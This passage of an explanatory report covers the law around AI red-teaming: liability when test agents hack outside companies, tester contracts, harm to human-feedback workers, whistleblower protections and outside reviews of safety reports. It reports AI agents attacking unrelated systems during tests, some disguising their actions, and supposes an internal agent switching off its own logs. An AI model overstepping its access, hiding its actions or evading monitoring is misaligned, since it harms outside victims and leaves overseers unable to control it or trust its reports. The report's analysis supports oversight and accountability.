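Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow law to a promise from the Justice Department or an executive order, since a later administration can withdraw either. Because some people fear that offenders would pose as testers, she suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and people under contract. That would make impostors easier to exclude, but it would also exclude independent researchers, whom the developer can't stop from publishing embarrassing results.

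### What a safe harbour covers

Developers' usage policies generally forbid trying to get harmful answers out of a model, and breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service. Ordinary red-teaming without special permission can therefore be a breach of contract. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people from certain consequences if they follow its conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts.

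Such a promise binds only the developer that makes it.

| Protection | What it covers | Whom it doesn't bind |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's promise | Lawsuits and account suspensions by that developer | Prosecutors, other developers, outsiders whom an agent harms |
| US Justice Department policy of 2022 | Federal hacking charges for good-faith security research | State prosecutors, people suing for damages |
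| Arkansas exception | State charges over abuse images | Federal prosecutors |
| UK testing defence, once available | Listed UK offences by authorised testers | Foreign prosecutors, people suing for damages |

The Justice Department's policy is also a poor fit for runaway agents. It protects people who look for a security flaw in order to get it fixed, and who try to avoid harm while doing so. When an agent in a capability test breaks into an unrelated company, the testers were not trying to improve that company's security.

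### When an agent breaks in

Liability under hacking laws usually depends on what a person knew or intended. For the basic offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the person must know that the access is unauthorised. The main US federal statute requires intentional access without authorisation. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to prove the knowledge or intent of someone involved in the test.

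Staff at Anthropic and Irregular believed that their test machines were offline, and that belief would be a good defense to a criminal charge. A tester who watched an agent attack a stranger's server and let it continue for the sake of the test result would have a much weaker defense.

Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that AISI's staff knew their agents were online. Knowing that an agent can reach outsiders is different from knowing that it will attack them. But after several public incidents, evaluators who repeat the same setup will find it harder to claim that an attack surprised them.

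An innocent tester may still face an investigation. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had contacted the FBI before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Investigators could have been looking for a criminal while the people who started the runs did not know they were involved.

### Who pays for the damage

A victim who sues for negligence doesn't have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. They have to show that someone owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused their loss. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known rule of thumb in 1947. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

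B < P × L

Suppose an evaluator skips a $5,000 check of the internet connection before starting 10,000 hacking runs. Anthropic's first review implied about a 19% chance of at least one break-in over that many runs, if repeated attacks on one company count as a single incident. If a break-in costs the victim $500,000, the expected loss is $95,000, nineteen times the cost of the check. The dollar figures are invented, and courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but a claimant could make a strong case with numbers like these.

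The victim could in principle sue the employee who started the run. But an employer normally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, so the victim is more likely to sue the employer. A self-employed tester may have no employer to pay on their behalf.

Dividing responsibility between companies is harder. Irregular, the vendor, had built the environment, and Anthropic, the developer, had supplied the model. Anthropic said that its usual classifiers and monitoring, which were off during these tests, would have blocked the behaviour. A victim could use that statement against Anthropic and the open connection against Irregular. The two companies could agree by contract how to share the cost, but that wouldn't reduce what the victim could claim from either.

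The victim would need evidence, and the companies that ran the test hold most of it. Some of the victims at Irregular learned of the break-ins only from Anthropic. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their contracts with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of such incidents. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, recommends vetting vendors carefully and having robust contracts with them. Neither measure helps an outsider who has no contract, which is one reason governments have become involved.

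### California and the European Commission

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents carried out the attack and that it had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards for the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Many capability tests require leaving some safeguards off, so this acknowledgment isn't an admission of negligence. The court will have to decide whether the remaining precautions were adequate, and had not done so by early December.

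METR's investigation established a good deal about what the agents did, and California may try to use its findings. METR did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The European Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

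The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the tests. The companies could argue that an accidental escape is not a real-world test, because nobody planned one. The Commission could reply that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks that come from *developing* them. That duty would achieve little if it began only at launch, so the Commission seems to have the better argument for those models. The exclusion is also less useful for tests of a model that is already on sale.

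Even if the exemption applies, it removes only duties under the AI Act. The owner of a hacked computer could still sue, and the police could still investigate.

### What employers owe the people doing the work

US workplace-safety law was written mainly with physical injuries in mind. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to remove recognised hazards likely to cause "death or serious physical harm". OSHA has no specific standard for psychological harm. Employers don't have to record a mental illness as work-related unless the employee volunteers a professional's opinion that it is, so official injury records will miss many cases.

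Employees may be able to claim workers' compensation, insurance that pays for work injuries without requiring proof of fault. In return, they usually give up the right to sue their employer for negligence. The rules for psychological injuries vary by state and can be strict. In California, work must be the main cause of the injury, and the employee must usually have worked for the employer for at least six months, so a red-teamer on a three-month project might not qualify.

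Independent contractors are generally outside both systems. They can still sue for negligence, but they have to prove fault and may wait years for money. Proving that the work made them ill is also difficult without a baseline measurement.

UK employers have a broader duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires them to protect employees' health as far as is reasonably practicable and counts mental impairment as an injury. They must also assess the risks of the work. The Act also covers non-employees whom a company's activities may affect, so a company can't avoid all responsibility by hiring freelancers. But it offers little protection to a contractor in Nairobi who rates answers from the same company's model.

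UK employees can also sue for psychiatric injury if their employer should have foreseen it. Courts often ask whether the employer knew that the particular employee was struggling. In *Melville v Home Office* (2005), a prison healthcare officer who had dealt with suicides didn't have to show this, because the Home Office had recognised in its own documents that such work could injure people. A developer that warns in its internal guidance that red-teaming can traumatise staff might be in a similar position. Deleting the warning would be a mistake, because a court could still find that the company ought to have known of the risk.

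In the EU, Directive 89/391 requires employers to ensure workers' health and safety "in every aspect related to the work". They should avoid risks where possible, combat the rest at source, and put collective protection ahead of individual protection. This order is close to the hierarchy of controls. An employer that offers counselling while assigning testers hundreds of images they don't need to view would have trouble showing that it had followed it.

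The EU directive protects workers with an employer, so contractor status matters here too. A newer directive on platform work requires member states to presume that someone is an employee if the facts show that the platform controls and directs them, though the platform can try to rebut that presumption. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It could help data workers in the EU whose tasks, pay and ratings come through an app, but not those outside the EU.

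### Schuster v. Scale AI and the moderators' cases

The plaintiffs in *Schuster v. Scale AI* did the kind of work that human-feedback contractors do. They call themselves "taskers" and worked as independent contractors. According to a summary of their complaint by Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, they allege that they had to enter and monitor material about suicide, child sexual assault and violence, sometimes in hours-long conversations with an AI. They say that the work caused PTSD, depression and anxiety, and that they had too little warning and support.

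The plaintiffs are suing for negligence and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. They also describe moral injury and "institutional betrayal", the harm that can follow when an employer fails to prevent or respond properly to distressing conditions. Epstein Becker Green's undated account describes the proposed class action as pending in federal court in northern California and mentions no ruling on these claims.

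Content moderators have brought similar cases for years, but courts have rarely decided whether the work caused their illness.

| Case | Outcome | Finding that the work caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook moderators in the US | $52 million settlement in 2020 | No |
| YouTube moderators in the US | $4.3 million settlement in 2022 | No |
| Reece Young v. TikTok | Settlement in August 2025, terms undisclosed | No |
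| Ashley Velez v. TikTok | Sent to arbitration | No |
| Meta moderators in Kenya | Appeal court ruled in 2024 that they could sue Meta there | No |
| Moderator for a Meta contractor in Barcelona | Court classed his illness as a work accident in 2024 | Yes |
| *Schuster v. Scale AI* | Described as pending | No |

The Facebook settlement covered about 11,250 people, an average of roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. The basic payment was $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could claim more. Settlements like this pay people sooner than a trial would, but they don't establish what legal duties a platform has to its moderators, so the next group to sue has to argue that question again.

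Vendors had hired both Young and Velez to review videos for TikTok. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed Young's case after the settlement. Velez had signed an arbitration agreement with her vendor, Telus, to which TikTok was not a party. Courthouse News reported that the judge rejected one of TikTok's arguments as leading to "absurd results", but he still sent her case to private arbitration. A contractor who agrees to arbitrate disputes with a vendor may therefore also lose the chance to sue the developer in court.

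Epstein Becker Green advises employers to provide warnings, opt-outs and mental-health care, and to investigate complaints. A record of these measures would help an employer defend itself in court.

### What a tester should have in writing

None of this is legal advice. Legal risks and duties vary by country and contract, and a tester should take the draft agreement to their own lawyer, because the company's lawyer represents the company. Before starting, the tester should have an authorisation, a scope, an indemnity and a contact for incidents in writing.

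The authorisation should name the tester, the model, the dates and the safeguards that will be off, and someone with the power to approve the test should sign it. A developer can permit access only to its own systems, so the owner of any other computer the agent may attack has to agree separately. In the UK, the developer's permission is not enough for tests involving abuse images, which need a government authorisation under regulations that are in force.

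The scope should list the permitted targets and actions, and specify whether the agent may use the internet. It should also cover illegal material that appears by accident. A tester who gets an abuse image while testing for something else should stop, avoid making copies, and know whom to tell. Emailing the image to a colleague as evidence could be another offence.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's losses and legal costs. It should protect the tester personally as well as their organisation, pay for a lawyer during an investigation, and continue after the contract ends. If a contract caps the indemnity at the tester's $20,000 fee and the tester spends $150,000 on their defence, they may have to pay the other $130,000 themselves, even if they did nothing wrong. An indemnity can't prevent a prison sentence, and it is worth little if the company that gave it can't pay.

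The agreement should name a contact for incidents at each organisation, confirm that the tester may stop the run, and specify who will notify the victim and the authorities. It should also let the tester keep a secure copy of the relevant logs, excluding any material that is illegal to possess. Confidentiality terms should let the tester talk to a lawyer and a doctor, and make any report to the authorities that whistleblower law protects.

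## Reporting a hazard and checking the company's account from outside

A contract that permits every report protected by whistleblower law is useful only if the tester knows which reports the law protects. Protection depends on the tester's job, the danger they have seen and whom they tell. An employee and someone who works for a vendor can have very different rights even if they notice the same fault.

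### From a supervisor to the public

Suppose a red-teamer in California finds that an internal agent has been switching off its own logs for weeks. The most relevant law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Staff at other developers couldn't be sure the law covered them.

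The red-teamer would normally tell a supervisor first. SB 53 protects this report if the red-teamer is a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They also need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but a court may have to decide. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not of dangers that are legal.

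If the supervisor does nothing, the red-teamer can go to an internal safety body. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must let covered employees report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports and responses quarterly with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

A company may soon identify an anonymous reporter if only four people could have seen the missing logs, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest hunch can therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

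Covered employees can also report to California's attorney general or a federal authority without telling the company first. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent, so a researcher who does this has to accept the legal risk personally. But publicity can work quickly. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher went public in September 2026 with concerns about AI escaping human control, and that US lawmakers were soon calling for new rules.

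SB 53's protections against retaliation don't cover a contractor on the same project, unless the contractor can persuade a court that they were really an employee. They don't cover outside evaluators either. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the Act doesn't prevent a vendor from refusing to give a contractor more work afterwards.

### What a confidentiality agreement can still block

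SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report to a supervisor, the attorney general or a federal authority. A confidentiality agreement can still stop the employee from telling a journalist or a researcher at another organisation.

Federal trade-secret law gives contractors a narrower protection. People can't be held liable for revealing a trade secret if they disclose it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. This doesn't protect them from losing their job.

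In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details. Such an agreement can weaken a warning even if it doesn't prevent one, because people who leave out specifics to comply are easier to dismiss.

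### Which dangers count in California

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

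Few testers could estimate this. The red-teamer knows that the agent switches off its logs, but not whether the result would be 5 injuries or 500. LawAI worries that the uncertainty will deter people from reporting.

The company's duty to report is also narrow. It must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of critical incident are defined so that they count only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

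The Irregular break-ins don't clearly meet this definition, because nobody was hurt and the models were not trying to deceive Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack comes closer, since some of OpenAI's agents disguised their actions, but OpenAI could argue that this didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

The red-teamer may find it easier to report a breach of the company's safety framework. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and not make materially false statements about how they are following it. If the framework promises that the company logs all its internal agents, the red-teamer can report that the promise is false without predicting how many people might die. California's general law also protects other employees who report such a breach. LawAI considers this SB 53's major success.

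### What happens after retaliation

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation, and employees seldom have access to the discussions in which managers decided to dismiss them.

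A court can grant temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other covered employees into silence. An employee who wins can recover reasonable legal fees.

The fines are much weaker. According to LawAI, the maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The same company could pay up to $1 million for making a false statement about its safety framework.

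### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same rules on internal use as SB 53. Whistleblower protection in New York comes mainly from the state's general labour law, which covers independent contractors as well as employees. That law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can qualify.

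The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks. The enforceable rights come from the EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects employees, self-employed people and those who work for contractors and suppliers. Confidentiality agreements can't remove these rights.

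| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Nearly identical | Code signatories describe their use to the EU's AI Office |
| Who can report | Covered employees; other employees for breaches of law | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors and suppliers' workers |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risk or breach of law | Danger to public health or safety, or breach of law | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws |
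| Remedy | Damages, court orders, legal fees | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages | Varies by country; the employer must justify the punishment |
| Going public | Not explicitly protected | Not protected | Protected in some cases, such as imminent danger |

A human-feedback contractor in Dublin therefore has stronger protection on paper than one in San Francisco. A contractor in Nairobi would struggle to use any of these laws against a local vendor.

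### Harm to the workers themselves

None of the three AI frameworks has rules designed to protect the people who do the testing. Suppose a vendor gives 200 contractors graphic material for months without warning them, and 60 develop post-traumatic stress disorder. More than 50 people may have been seriously injured, but SB 53 would not count this as a catastrophic risk because the injuries did not come from a single incident and the model did not build a weapon, commit a crime or escape.

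The EU framework comes closest. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health, and the Code requires signatories to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. But the definition refers to an incident or malfunction, and a model that writes a violent scene on request is doing what the tester asked, so any resulting harm to the tester may not qualify.

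Workers can sometimes use older laws. In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects employees who complain about unsafe conditions, but they have only 30 days to file a retaliation complaint. Most US employees who aren't managers also have the right to discuss working conditions with one another. Neither right extends to independent contractors. In the EU, the general workplace-safety directive bars employers from putting workers at a disadvantage for asking them to remove a hazard.

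These laws protect people who complain, but don't necessarily require the employer to fix the problem. An employee in California could safely report the violent assignments as a suspected breach of workplace-safety law, but the regulator might then find that no rule on psychological harm applied.

### What companies should report about internal use

A government that receives regular reports on internal use can learn about hazards without waiting for an employee to risk their job by reporting them. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments. But the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

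Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose a common format for risk reports under the Californian, New York and EU rules. A company would report on the danger of models misbehaving on their own and the danger of insiders misusing or stealing them. For each, it would assess the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. The company should use this evidence to argue that the model is safe enough to use, and include the strongest arguments against that conclusion.

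Three questions determine when the company has to report:

1. Is the system riskier than anything the company has released? It may be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out.
2. If so, has the risk increased enough to undermine the last safety argument, or has there been a significant and unforeseen incident? The company then has 14 days to update its report.
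3. If not, have three months passed since the last report? A shorter quarterly update is then enough.

For example, if a company gives staff a helpful-only version of a released model on 1 March, that version is in scope because it lacks refusals. If the missing refusals also undermine the existing safety argument, an update is due by 15 March. A single new tool in April could usually wait for the quarterly report.

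An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the public announcement. On a quarterly schedule, a company could use a model for that long before any report on it was due. Delaney and colleagues' 14-day limit would have set the deadline at 10 March.

They want companies to tell regulators how many employees and contractors can use models with reduced filters. Someone compiling that figure at Anthropic might have found the contractor classifier gap. They also want companies to report incidents of concerning behaviour even when the harm was small.

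But the proposal treats workers mainly as possible insider threats or as sources of information. It doesn't measure how much disturbing material they see or how many become ill. It also leaves out unintentional capability failures, so a report might not mention an agent that deletes a colleague's jobs by mistake. A regulator could add both without changing the schedule.

Delaney and colleagues would judge internal use by whether it adds meaningful risk beyond what public AI systems pose. Companies would then not have to prove that a model is perfectly safe. But using the same internal model would become easier to justify as public models became more dangerous, even if the people working with it were no safer.

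### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that became public around the start of October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

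The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the researchers' letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

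According to reports later in October, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had co-written METR's investigation of the attack. OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

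OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling such conversations. A description of an unreleased model could help a competitor or a thief, and a company can't check messages that have disappeared. But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and using them doesn't prove a leak. The missing messages might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI has not published evidence that would let an outsider decide between the two accounts.

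It is also unclear whether SB 53 would help the researchers. They probably count as covered employees, but the law does not protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt. They would have a stronger claim if they could show that concerns they had raised with managers contributed to their firing. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

An earlier dismissal at OpenAI led to a similar dispute. CNN (2026) reported that the company fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", and said the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised. These two disputed cases show why it matters who has to prove the reason for a firing, though they don't establish a pattern of retaliation.

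On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They wrote, citing *The New York Times*, that months before the Hugging Face attack two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

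In their letter, the three researchers said they feared the dismissals had chilled open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to fire them, because colleagues still don't know exactly which conduct broke the rules. A company could reduce the problem by giving staff who work with outside evaluators a written list of approved contacts, topics and channels before the first conversation.

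Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, took the dismissals as evidence that the public currently hears about a safety incident only if the AI company involved chooses to disclose it. This is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, but it is much closer to the truth for incidents that harm only the company's own staff and systems.

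### What an outside reviewer adds

An outside reviewer with access to confidential material can tell the public whether the missing parts would change a reader's conclusions. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts with and without redactions. In March 2026 it reviewed two versions of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and promised to publish an update if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though some areas needed more analysis.

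In its assessment of internal agents at four companies, METR stated that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. This spares readers from guessing whether a redaction hides a serious problem, though they still have to trust METR.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

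METR's reasons are more informative than its agreement. Delaney and colleagues warn that safety arguments based on what a model cannot do are the most likely to fail over time, because each new model can do more. METR's doubts about monitoring also matter directly to employees, who rely on monitoring to catch an agent that acts through their accounts. Someone who read only the public report would have overestimated that protection.

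METR also reported in October that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents had gaps, which lends some support to the two employees' earlier warning. Outside findings like this can help people who raised similar concerns inside a company, because managers can no longer dismiss the problem as one person's opinion.

Reviewers, in turn, depend on employees. Documents can show how monitoring should work, but an engineer may be the only person who knows about a particular failure, and may keep quiet after seeing colleagues lose their jobs for talking to outsiders.
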